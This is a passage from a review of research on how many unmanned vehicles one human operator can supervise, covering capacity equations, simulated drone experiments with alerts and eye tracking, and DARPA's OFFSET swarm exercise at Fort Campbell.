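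The equation also overstates the effect of queues because it counts some of the operator's time twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is servicing another, and the calculation already includes that service. The equation's treatment of time lost to unawareness is reasonable, because as Cummings and Mitchell measured it, the operator was doing nothing else during that time. They offered the equation as an upper limit, not an exact prediction, but the double counting can produce a number below the true capacity, so the equation is unreliable as an upper limit too.

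Another difficulty is that the waits depend on the number of vehicles, so experiments with different numbers of drones would give different capacity estimates for the same operator and type of drone. Suppose a delivery drone waits unnoticed for 14 seconds per drone under the operator's control, because the operator takes longer to check on more drones. An experiment with five drones would find a wait of 70 seconds and give an estimate of five. With three drones, the wait would be 42 seconds and the estimate almost six. With eight, the wait would be 112 seconds and the estimate about four.

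The measure of lost awareness is also uncertain, because an operator who is not clicking may be unaware of a problem or may be thinking about it. The people overseeing AI agents may likewise have been thinking when they stopped typing. A record of the operator's gaze might help distinguish thought from inattention.

### Waits that grow with workload

Nehme and Cummings noted that neither version of fan-out says how well a mission will go. For that, Carl Nehme built a simulation, which he describes in his doctoral thesis. In Nehme (2009), *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, the operator is a single server who deals with one event at a time. ("Event" here means any task for the operator, such as an image to analyse.)

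Some events come from the vehicles. For example, after the operator analyses an image, the vehicle must fly to its next target before it can send another. Other events, such as a new danger area, come from the surroundings at times that do not depend on the operator. Operators also create work for themselves when they change a route that was already acceptable. The simulation moves from one event to the next and records how long each vehicle waits, how busy the operator is and how many tasks get done. Unlike fan-out, it can represent a team of different vehicles with different needs.

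Nehme represented lost awareness as a delay between when a vehicle needs help and when the simulated operator notices and the event joins the queue. The delay depends on *utilization*, the share of recent time that the operator has spent on tasks. Nehme proposed a U-shaped curve, in which people notice problems late when they have too little or too much to do.

As an illustration, suppose that the delay is shortest, at 5 seconds, when the operator is busy half the time, and rises to 45 seconds at either extreme. If *u* is utilization, a curve of this kind is

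delay = 5 + 160 (*u* − 0.5)²

The delay is 11 seconds at 70 percent utilization and 31 seconds at 90 percent. An extra vehicle therefore adds its own work and also makes the operator slower to notice problems on all the others.

Nehme's argument for the curve was indirect. In 1955, Donald Hebb proposed that people perform worst when their arousal is very low or very high. Nehme used utilization as a proxy for arousal. He then cited research that measures situation awareness through performance, and concluded that utilization must also be related to awareness. Each step is open to doubt, so the curve needed to be supported by data. A busy person is not necessarily highly aroused, and performance depends on much besides awareness.

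*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment in which 74 participants supervised simulated teams of different vehicles. The paper measures how long vehicles waited because of delays in switching attention, and calls these periods "wait times due to attention inefficiencies." The new name is more cautious because it describes a delay without implying anything about what the operator was aware of. The waits were significantly related to utilization and were longer when utilization was high, as on the busy side of Nehme's curve.

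The researchers then put the measured relation into the simulation, which made it reproduce the participants' results more accurately and better predict the results of teams with a different make-up. The predictions matter more because Carbonell's colleagues had adjusted their model to the same flights they used to judge it, whereas this relation also improved results for teams other than the one on which it was measured.

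The experiment does not establish that being busy caused the delays, because a person who works slowly will be busy for more of the session and may also be slow to notice things. This matters little for predicting a team's average performance, but a designer who cuts the workload to help people notice things faster is assuming that being busy slows them down. Nehme's thesis offers some encouragement. He used his simulation to identify design changes and made several of them, and further experiments confirmed the predicted benefit.

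### Letting a model choose the robot

If operators lose time by attending to the wrong vehicle, a computer might choose which vehicle they attend to. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea in a simulated search of a building. The operator had eight minutes to send robots in, collect as many of 22 tokens as possible and get the robots out. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. To pick up a token, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for searching a camera image.

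In an earlier study with this simulation, sixteen people each worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six. With eight, most operators sent in more robots than they could look after, then spent the last minute hurrying them out without tokens, often too late. They could have avoided the loss by leaving two robots outside, but only three people used fewer robots than they had. The best team size therefore depended on the operators' strategy as well as the robots.

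Crandall and colleagues built a simulation from four things they had observed:

- how a robot's situation changed while the operator was helping it
- how it changed while the robot was alone
- how long operators took to decide which robot to help
- which robot they chose

Crandall and Cummings (2008) had used such a simulation in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. With data from one condition of a 64-person study, they predicted reasonably well how changes to the interface and to the robots' autonomy would affect results. The researchers now kept the first three parts unchanged and looked for a better way to choose robots.

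The researchers considered strategies that rank the robots' situations, such as waiting for a destination, needing a new route or being ready to pick up a token. The ranking could change every minute. With 24 possible rankings and eight minutes, there were 24⁸ strategies, or about 110 billion, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The best strategy it found gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes, and high priority to rerouting those inside from the sixth minute. For teams of eight, the simulation predicted that operators who followed this strategy would score nearly three points more.

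Twelve new participants then tried three ways of selecting robots, each with a team of eight. In Manual Mode, they chose for themselves. In Guided Mode, they also chose, but the computer highlighted the robots it recommended. In Auto Mode, they clicked a button marked "Next" and the computer chose, although they could exclude a robot from its choices.

The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lower in Auto Mode than in the other two modes, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.61). Participants' choices matched the computer's strategy about 50 percent of the time in Manual Mode, 60 percent in Guided Mode and over 95 percent in Auto Mode. Random choices would have matched it 30 percent of the time.

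### Why dictating failed

Crandall and colleagues attributed the failure partly to the time people needed with each robot. Interactions in Auto Mode lasted about 1.6 seconds longer than in Manual Mode and 1.0 second longer than in Guided Mode. People who had not chosen the robot themselves sometimes had to work out its situation before helping it, while those who had chosen it had presumably done some of this thinking already. Over forty interactions, the extra 1.6 seconds adds up to more than a minute of an eight-minute mission.

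The simulation did not account for this because it assumed that changing which robots got attention would not change how long each interaction took. It predicted too many tokens and fewer than half as many lost robots as the researchers observed. When they entered the longer interaction times, both predictions came close to the results. This supports their explanation, although they made the correction after seeing the data.

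Another weakness was that a small change in equipment could invalidate the model's predictions. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade inadvertently made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and the average map search fell from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to enter the new search times before they could judge the model. They concluded that an unforeseen change will eventually affect any model used to dictate attention, and that the operator must then be free to overrule it.

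Many participants also disliked taking orders. Eight of the twelve ranked Auto Mode last, and eight ranked Guided Mode first. Nine of the twelve did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, but several said the highlighting had alerted them to robots they might otherwise have missed.

Crandall and colleagues recommend that models should "guide rather than dictate" attention. The scores alone do not support this, because guidance did not significantly improve them either, and twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest difference between the modes. Participants also reported a lower workload in Auto Mode, which could matter over a long shift. The better argument for guidance is that it does less harm when the model is wrong, and this experiment produced two clear examples of such errors.

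### What came from the instrument models

The vehicle studies resemble the older work in many ways, but their citations show a narrower debt.

| Work | Earlier research it cites | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | A 1951 report edited by Fitts; Schmidt's 1978 queueing study of air traffic controllers | People solve one complex problem at a time; performance suffers above 70 percent utilization |
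| Nehme | Senders, Carbonell, Schmidt, Tulga and Sheridan | The operator as a single server who samples; the choice between important and urgent tasks |
| Crandall and colleagues | Sheridan and Tulga; Moray | People schedule tasks poorly, especially under time pressure |

Cummings and Mitchell do not cite Senders, Carbonell or Tulga, though they cite Sheridan on levels of automation and thank him for comments on the paper. Yet the fan-out formula they started from uses the same arithmetic as Senders's load equation. In fan-out terms, a dial that needs a 0.4-second look every 5 seconds has an interaction time of 0.4 seconds and a neglect time of 4.6 seconds. The formula gives 4.6/0.4 + 1, or 12.5 dials, the same as Senders's equation. This match does not prove borrowing, because anyone who divides a person's time among identical tasks would get the same result.

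Nehme cites Senders for the view that an operator has a single channel and works from samples, and Carbonell and his colleagues for treating a pilot at an instrument panel as a single server. He takes from Tulga and Sheridan the finding that people under heavy load do best to put important tasks before urgent ones. These ideas reached the 2010 study through his simulation. His vehicle events also circulate much as Senders and Posner's displays do, but he cites later work on queueing networks by Lazowska and colleagues for this feature.

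Crandall and colleagues took an observation from Sheridan and Tulga, not a method. They compare their own operators' mistakes with those of Tulga's participants, who they say could not find the best scheduling rules. That reading is harsh, because people in the earlier experiment earned almost as much as the planning program.

None of these vehicle models uses bandwidth or a risk that grows while a channel goes unwatched. In Carbonell's model, instruments queue for the pilot's attention, and the pilot may look at one and find nothing wrong. Nehme's simulated operator has a queue of problems instead, so he never spends time checking a vehicle that turns out to be fine. Fan-out also omits these checks, even when it includes waiting times.

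Routine checks on vehicles can take up much of an operator's day. Suppose that the delivery drones raise no alerts, and that their operator looks at each one for 2 seconds every 30 seconds. Looking takes nearly 7 percent of the operator's time per drone, in addition to the roughly 9 percent that service takes. One person can then handle six drones instead of eleven, even if no drone ever has to wait for service.

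## Simulated drone missions: where operators look and what they miss

The capacity equations estimate how many drones one person can handle, but they do not predict which tasks will suffer when that person gets another drone. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) measured these effects in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. Thirty-six student pilots at the University of Illinois each flew one simulated drone in one mission and two in another.

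### Adding a second drone

Each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The monitor showed a camera view of the ground, a map, a box for instructions and four gauges. The pilot flew to ten places in turn and reported what was there, for example how many tanks stood beside a building. On the way, the pilot searched the camera view for camouflaged bunkers, which were hard to see without looking straight at them. The pilot also had to notice system failures, in which the bar on a gauge drifted into a red zone and stayed there for about 30 seconds.

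The gauges moved slowly, with bandwidths of 0.01 to 0.025 cycles per second. Senders's load equation puts the time needed to monitor one drone's four gauges at no more than 8 percent of a pilot's time, assuming each look lasts 0.4 seconds. The pilots therefore had time to watch two sets of gauges, if their other tasks allowed it.

Twelve pilots steered by hand and read everything from the screen. Another twelve steered by hand but heard their instructions and an alarm for each failure. The last twelve typed in each destination and let an autopilot fly there. Each cell of the table gives the result with one drone, then with two.

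| Measure | No assistance | Auditory alerts | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged targets found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| Failures detected | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to detect a failure (seconds) | 7.2 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 11.2 |
| Time to report on a destination (seconds) | 28.8 → 29.1 | 21.9 → 26.9 | 21.2 → 25.6 |

The second drone had no significant effect on how well pilots kept to their course or reported on their destinations. They evidently protected the main mission at the expense of the search for hidden targets, as the value term in SEEV would suggest. Pilots without assistance also took significantly longer to detect failures when they had a second drone. They detected fewer failures too, but that difference could be due to chance.

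Pilots with two drones may still have found more targets in total. If each drone passed one target on each of its ten legs, unassisted pilots found about six of ten targets with one drone and eight of twenty with two. That is an improvement if the goal is to find as many targets as possible, but not if every target must be found.

The autopilot helped the search in two ways. It flew straight, so every target came into the camera's view, while pilots steering two drones by hand brought only 68 percent into view. It also freed the pilots' attention. Of the targets that came into view, pilots with two drones found 52 percent when steering by hand and 79 percent with the autopilot. With one drone, they found 76 and 92 percent, so freeing their attention helped more when they had two drones to watch.

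Auditory alerts had a narrower effect. With them, pilots detected failures almost as well when flying two drones as when flying one, but they were no better at finding targets. Wickens and colleagues suggested that the alerts replaced only short glances at the gauges, which had taken too little time to affect the search.

The researchers gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" when asked whether one person can control two drones. Pilots overlooked more targets with two drones than with one, even with an autopilot that never failed.

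### Switching between screens

The second drone added 3.8 seconds to the time unassisted pilots took to detect a failure, but this delay does not show how often they switched between the monitors. The researchers thought pilots might have switched about every three seconds. A pilot who spent 15 seconds at each monitor in turn and noticed any failure there at once would have the same average delay, because half of all failures would begin on the other monitor and go unnoticed for 7.5 seconds on average. Eye tracking could have distinguished the two patterns, but the researchers did not record eye movements.

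When tasks on the two monitors overlapped, pilots usually took longer to finish both than the sum of their times for each alone, which suggests that switching between them took extra time. With auditory alerts, pilots handled some combinations of an inspection and a failure in less time than that sum, but there were too few cases for a statistical test.

Under a strict single-channel assumption, pilots would finish the first task before starting a second, so the earlier the second task arrived, the longer it would wait. The data did not show this pattern. Pilots seem to have switched to the second task before finishing the first. They also tended to complete the first task sooner when the second arrived early, perhaps by working harder.

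The difference between seeing and hearing also limits models that treat attention as a single pool. The researchers rated each task's difficulty and added the ratings of tasks that pilots had to do at the same time. Across the six combinations of drones and assistance, these totals correlated at 0.93 with the share of targets found, but at only 0.18 with the time to detect failures. A model of where operators look would also need to account for hearing, because an operator can hear a sound while looking at the wrong screen.

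An operator who hears an alarm may still ignore it. In an earlier experiment with one drone, alarms did not help pilots who were busy inspecting a target. Alarms did help such pilots in the new experiment, which the researchers attributed to the addition of $10 and $5 prizes for the two best pilots in each group of six. If they are right, the earlier pilots could have responded but chose to finish what they were doing. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed.

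### Alerts that make mistakes

The alarms in that experiment were always right. Real alerts rely on uncertain sensor readings, so their designers must choose between a sensitive setting that produces false alarms and a less sensitive one that misses failures.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alert. *Reliance* is trusting that all is well while the alert is silent, and so not checking the gauges. *Compliance* is responding promptly when it sounds. Misses should weaken reliance, and false alarms should weaken compliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this in two simulated drone experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, but they had to infer where the pilots were looking from the pilots' performance.

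Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one drone on much the same mission, with ten system failures. One group had no alert, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alert missed one failure and gave three false alarms, while the fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of mistake to expect.

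| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the camera view | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Time looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges while inspecting a target (seconds) | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |

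The first three rows cover periods when the pilots were not inspecting a target, and they detected every failure then, whatever alert they had. While inspecting a target, pilots with either imperfect alert detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alert. The percentages are rough because each pilot met only ten failures, and only some occurred during inspections.

The eye movements largely fit Meyer's distinction. Pilots whose alert tended to miss failures watched the gauges more and the camera view less, but when the alert sounded they looked as quickly as pilots with a perfect alert. Pilots who expected false alarms took about four times as long to look and then about seven seconds longer to respond, presumably because they were checking whether the failure was real.

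Pilots with the miss-prone alert watched the gauges more than they should have under a sampling model. The alert caught 70 percent of failures, so silent failures were only 30 percent as common as for pilots with no alert. By the square-root rule for silent faults, pilots with the alert should have looked at the gauges about 55 percent as often as pilots without it. If their looks were equally long, that would have taken about 7 percent of their time, but they spent 19 percent. They may have overestimated the danger because they were told that the alert might miss failures. Their extra watching was the opposite of complacency, the usual worry about automation, but it did not help them detect failures.

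False alarms also affected reliance, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. Pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms spent twice as much time looking at the gauges as those with a perfect alert, although the false-alarm-prone alert missed only one failure. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this more thoroughly in a laboratory task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In the 80 scored trials, one group's alert caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while another group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

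Students with the first alert could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. Yet they steered significantly worse at those times than students with a perfect alert, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. They also told failures from normal readings less accurately than students with the miss-prone alert, who caught about 95 percent of the failures that their alert missed.

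Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses, and they cite a similar finding by Levinthal and Wickens with several drones. The result still depends on how much harm an error causes. The students could catch most of the failures the alarm missed because failures were frequent and there was only one gauge. An operator with many gauges and rare failures might catch far fewer.

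### Predicting which danger an operator will miss

An alert could avoid some unnecessary interruptions if it sounded only when the operator seemed likely to miss the problem. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have tried to predict this from eye movements. *Single operator, multiple robots* (Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton, 2010) proposed a model of the operator's situation awareness. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) turned the ideas behind fan-out into a model that predicts, during the mission, whether the operator will fail to keep a drone out of danger.

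In the simulation, one operator supervises five drones that fly in straight lines to targets on a map. The map has 18 circular hazard areas, and every four seconds one of them jumps to a new place. Drones are damaged when they cross a hazard, but the operator can reroute them around it. When a drone reaches its target, the operator searches a photograph for an object and cannot reroute any drone until the search is finished.

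The model has three predictors, each based on a term in the fan-out equation:

- how long the operator took to look at the objects involved in the danger, which stands for the wait caused by misdirected attention
- how many times the operator's eyes rested on unrelated objects, which stands for the queue wait
- how much time there is between the moment the drone's path first crosses a hazard and the moment the drone will reach it, which stands for neglect time

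The model calculates the probability of damage twice a second, and the hazard flashes blue if that probability exceeds a threshold. Breslow and colleagues report that the model "generalized well" to variants of the task, and that its alerts halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts. This reduction does not show how often the predictions were right, because some operators who responded to a flash might have acted in time without it.

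*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) tested how much the place and timing of the alerts matter. In the first experiment, the model triggered alerts for 22 students. In one condition the correct hazard flashed, and in the other a randomly chosen one did. Drones suffered damage 1.9 times on average with correct alerts and 4.0 times with misplaced ones. Misplaced alerts may draw the eyes away from real dangers, so this difference probably exaggerates the benefit of correct alerts over none.

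The second experiment is a harder test of whether eye movements are worth measuring, because it compares the model's alerts with a simple alert that flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard. Each of the 45 students had one type of alert. Damage averaged 3.8 with the model and 2.7 with the simple alert, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The eye tracker therefore gave no measurable advantage over an alert that needs only the drone's path.

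The timing of the alert did affect the kind of mistake students made. The simple alert came about 41 seconds before the drone would reach the hazard, and the model's alert about 27 seconds before. With the early alert, students more often looked at the danger, turned to something else and failed to return in time. With the later one, they acted sooner after looking, but there was some evidence that they more often failed to look at all. Gartenberg and colleagues suggested combining an early alert with a later one.

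Eye movements might be more useful where there are too many possible dangers to announce them all. Five drones on straight paths produce few enough alerts for one person to handle, and the computer can predict exactly where each drone will go. With more drones or less certain predictions, leaving out alerts about dangers already under control could prevent some of the distrust that false alarms cause. The two experiments did not test this.

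### Gaze as a sign of workload

The Naval Research Laboratory also developed the Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed (SCOUT), in which one person plans routes for several drones, monitors their sensors and answers messages. Researchers use such simulations to look for signs that an operator is becoming overloaded, so that a computer could move work to someone else before performance suffers.

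Pujitha Mannaru and co-workers analysed the eye movements of twenty people who flew simulated drone missions at three levels of difficulty, using two side-by-side displays. One of their measures was the *nearest neighbour index*, which shows whether fixations cluster or spread across the screen. It divides the average distance from each fixation to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the fixations fell at random. For example, 100 random fixations on a screen of 50 by 30 centimetres would lie about 1.9 centimetres from their nearest neighbours on average. If the actual average is 1.2 centimetres, the index is about 0.6, which indicates clustering.

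The researchers considered gaze measures effective indices of workload, and developed a way to calculate this clustering index when the eyes also wander casually over the screen. However, the index cannot show whether the operator is watching the right drone, because it may be the same for someone who is concentrating on a drone in trouble and someone who has forgotten the other drones.

The meaning of a gaze pattern also depends on how busy the operator is. Devlin and co-workers studied how a change in workload affects drone operators afterward. Operators performed worse when they used focal attention, examining one place closely, during periods of low workload. A system that scored close examination as good monitoring would have misjudged them.

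*Multiple-UAV Operators’ Workload* (Lim, 2019) tested a control station whose display adapted to where the operator was looking. Eye measures from thirty volunteers suggested a lower workload, but that does not necessarily mean they missed fewer events.

A more direct measure is how quickly operators can find a drone when asked about it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*, a pilot in a helicopter simulator assigned tasks to drones on a tactical map, starting with one drone. To see how adding drones affected the pilot's awareness, the researchers asked where particular drones were and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to reach them. This measures whether the pilot remembers where to look, but not whether the pilot would have checked that drone without being asked, which determines whether a silent fault goes unnoticed.

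The newest work, such as the 2026 studies by Jei and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, also uses gaze to support the operator or to learn why people switch views. It does not yet provide a tested curve showing how missed events vary with the number of drones.

### Short missions and frequent failures

Simulations are better at comparing displays than at predicting how many events a real operator will miss. Auditory alerts helped in the two-drone experiment partly because the monitors were more than 30 degrees apart, too far for either students or professionals to read both at once. The percentages of missed events are less likely to apply to real operators, because they depend on practice, motivation and how often things go wrong.

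The Illinois pilots had real flying experience but only 10 to 12 minutes of practice with the drones. The students in the Naval Research Laboratory experiments took part for course credit and worked two ten-minute sessions. In the second experiment, damage differed significantly between sessions, so performance had probably not stabilized. Senders's undergraduates kept getting better at detecting events for about twenty hours.

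Small groups of such participants also differ a good deal. With the same model and kind of alert, drones took damage 1.9 times on average in the first Naval Research Laboratory experiment and 3.8 times in the second. That difference is almost as large as the difference between correct and misplaced alerts.

Failures are also far more common in simulations than would be acceptable in real service. Suppose that a real drone develops a silent fault once every 100 hours. Someone supervising two drones would need 500 hours to encounter the ten failures that the student pilots encountered in nine short flights. Operators who expected failures as often as they occur in the laboratory would keep checking gauges that real experience would teach them to neglect. The pilots in the pooled cockpit studies, who missed 41 to 50 percent of completely surprising events, may therefore be a better guide to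 rare drone failures than the Illinois students, who missed 15 percent with one drone and no assistance.

Longer and quieter experiments can narrow this gap. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied prolonged low workload in people who controlled a network of unmanned vehicles with an automated planner. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 participants operate several simulated drones to test how time on task and the automation's reliability affect accuracy and dependence on the automation. Such experiments are closer to a real shift, but when they include fewer events, researchers need more participants to measure how often operators miss them.

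## One commander and a swarm of about a hundred robots

An operator can look at five drones in turn, but looking at a hundred for two seconds each would take more than three minutes and leave no time to give orders. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested an alternative in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. It aimed for a swarm of up to 250 air and ground robots that could help small infantry units in cities.

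### The exercise at Fort Campbell

The final field exercise took place in November 2021 at an Army training site at Fort Campbell, a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two teams took part, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon BBN swarm. They answer their title's question with "Yes!", but all three worked for the team they were studying, and both commanders had helped develop the system.

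The robots were small, fairly cheap quadcopters ($750 to $3,900) and wheeled rovers (about $3,600). They searched the town for printed markers that stood for hostile fighters, explosives, civilians or pieces of intelligence. Some markers had radio beacons that could disable a robot that came too close. A disabled robot had to reach a "medic" or return to the launch area before it could rejoin the mission. Shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours, but a quadcopter's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so people on the ground kept swapping batteries.

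The size of the swarm depends on what one counts. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* gives 130 robots. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, report up to 226 under one commander, apparently including simulated vehicles, which the team mixed with real ones. On 16 November, when official visitors watched, the team had 91 real vehicles ready. The commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Presumably fewer were moving at any one moment.

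### Orders to groups

The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a closed room and could hear the drones take off but not see them. The headset showed a model of the town that the commander could turn, enlarge and move. Robots appeared on it as small figures with coloured status markers. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment, radio connection and current task. A strip at the top showed the number of vehicles of each type, and side panels listed the tasks under way and the hazards found.

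Most orders were *tactics*, ready-made group behaviours such as patrolling a route or surrounding a building. With two clicks, the commander could have five drones inspect a building, one for the roof and four for the walls. A program called the dispatcher chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Before each shift, the team also prepared a mission plan, which the commander started with a signal. On 16 November the opening plan contained eight tactics. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

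The commander still had plenty to do. Walker and colleagues count an average of 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, or about one every 49 seconds if a shift lasted two hours.

The Northrop Grumman team used the same principle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that one user controlled 174 robots, and describes an opening plan that used nine tactics to deploy every available vehicle. But the team divided the supervisor's work among several people. A commander watched the situation and made decisions, an operator entered the orders, and a "health engineer" had a third computer, presumably to watch for technical faults. The Raytheon BBN commander also had help from safety spotters, technicians and a colleague who relayed messages, so in both teams the person giving orders did only part of the monitoring.

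### The group as a channel

In most sampling models, a channel is a dial, a video feed or a vehicle. For the OFFSET commander it was more often a group of robots, a task on a list or an alert. By Senders's load equation, looking at each of a hundred robots for 2 seconds every 30 seconds would take almost seven people. If the robots work in eight groups, looking at each group that often would take one person 53 percent of their time. But a look at a dozen robots probably takes longer than a look at one. At 3.75 seconds per look, the eight groups would take all of the commander's time. Adams and colleagues could not measure the commander's looks, because the headset had no eye tracker and the team's own did not fit under it.

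Ideally, according to Walker and colleagues, a swarm demands no more effort as it grows, because the operator treats it as a single entity. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, tested in the OFFSET setting, that comes close to this ideal. The operator specifies how the swarm should spread its presence over an area, and gives the same order to ten robots or two hundred.

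Walker and colleagues point out that fan-out does not apply to such a swarm, because no single robot waits for service. Frequent attention can even do harm, because a swarm needs time to settle after an order and has to start again if the commander changes the order too soon. Researchers call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone *neglect benevolence*. A swarm commander should therefore sometimes look without giving a new order, unlike the supervisor in Sheridan's model, who resets the controls at every look.

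Grouping makes a single robot's failure harder to see. Suppose a display shows only the average speed of *n* robots, whose speeds vary independently, and one robot stops. The average falls by only 1/*n* of that robot's speed, but the random variation in the average is smaller than one robot's by a factor of only √*n*. Relative to the random variation, the drop is therefore 1/√*n* as large as it would be on the robot's own display. In a group of 25, it is one fifth as large.

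Whether this matters depends on whether the robots are interchangeable. If one of twenty drones sweeping a field drops out, the others can cover its area. But when each of five drones inspects a different part of a building, losing the one assigned to the north wall leaves that wall uninspected, even though the other four are still working.

### Failures of single robots

The exercises produced many failures of this kind. According to Walker and colleagues, some robots developed hardware or radio faults that the dispatcher did not detect, so it kept assigning them tasks. Others got stuck on the terrain, or did not start a new task because they were still busy with an older one. When a robot stopped moving, the commander had to guess whether it had crashed, broken down or lost its connection. The system listed many unusable vehicles as idle, so its idle count overstated the reserve.

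Commanders inferred some of these faults from a robot's earlier behavior, and then stopped trusting the dispatcher to choose robots. They picked working robots by hand, especially late in a shift when faults had accumulated, so they were back to handling single vehicles instead of groups. One commander told Adams and colleagues that selecting vehicles individually was tedious and prone to error, and left no attention for "any higher level tasks."

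When the commander moved closer to one robot in the virtual town, he or she also saw less of everything else. The designers added spoken messages and sounds to announce failed tactics, disabled robots and new hazards. But the commander often had to talk to colleagues in a noisy room, and frequently ignored the sounds. Alerts had helped drone pilots in the simulated missions, where there were fewer voices to compete with the alerts.

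Live video could have shown some of what the summaries left out. The team tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Robots inside buildings could not send video at all.

Sometimes the whole display was wrong. On 17 November the commander launched a mission in strong wind while the interface was receiving no position data. Quadcopters of one model began falling almost immediately. The commander had to restore the data before ordering the rest of them home, about six minutes after the launch. In another shift, a commander described the team as "flying blind" when the positions were at least half a minute out of date.

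### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Neural networks trained on data from an earlier experiment, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft, converted these measurements into scores. The combined score ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload.

Over twelve shifts, the estimates averaged about 47. Only 377 of the 12,181, or 3 percent, reached overload, and none fell low enough to count as underload. The commanders' own ratings, given about every ten minutes, averaged 33 on a similar scale.

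The table covers nine of the twelve shifts. It omits the three in which the number of vehicles changed repeatedly or the records conflict. The last column gives the share of valid estimates that reached overload.

| Commander | Vehicles planned | Average workload | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 simulated | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| First | 31 real | 41.7 | 0% |
| First | 80 simulated | 45.3 | 0.9% |
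| First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 44.4 | 2.2% |
| First, sharing with the second | 140 real, 50 simulated | 42.2 | 0% |
| Second | 26 simulated | 47.7 | 0% |
| Second | 27 real | 48.4 | 2.3% |
| Second | 55 real, 25 simulated | 48.7 | 3.3% |
| Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 50.5 | 7.7% |

For the second commander, overload became more common as the swarm grew. But the largest swarm flew on the day of the official visit, when this commander reported the most stress. Stress raises heart rate, which the estimates partly depend on. The first commander was overloaded most often when commanding only 26 simulated vehicles, so workload evidently depended on much besides the number of robots.

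The peaks show better what made the work hard. The highest estimate of all, 70, came seven minutes into the official visit, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest overload that day lasted over three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Both times, the commander needed information about individual robots that the group display did not readily give. The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes, as the commander struggled to issue orders through a failing communications system.

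These estimates are weakest for visual workload, which matters most to a sampling model. The researchers had no eye tracker to measure it, so they used an average from the single-aircraft model. Having too much to look at therefore could not raise a commander's estimated total. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values around the average. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the missing visual measure as a clear limitation. The data support their conclusion that, by this measure, trained commanders were seldom overloaded, but do not show that the commanders were keeping watch over the swarm.

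### Missed events

The study did not count the failures or hazards that commanders overlooked, or measure how long problems went undiscovered. Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions. Walker and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the commander generally achieved "at least some of the scenario objectives" in each mission. They also report that the swarm surveyed every building in play and identified various threats there, but a swarm can find a hazard without its commander noticing the report.

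The exercise would have suited such a count because the organisers had placed 1,901 different markers around the town and knew what there was to find. The researchers also had video of the commander's display and logs of the orders. They could have compared the two to estimate how often a reported hazard or a stopped robot got no response, although the commander might sometimes have chosen not to respond.

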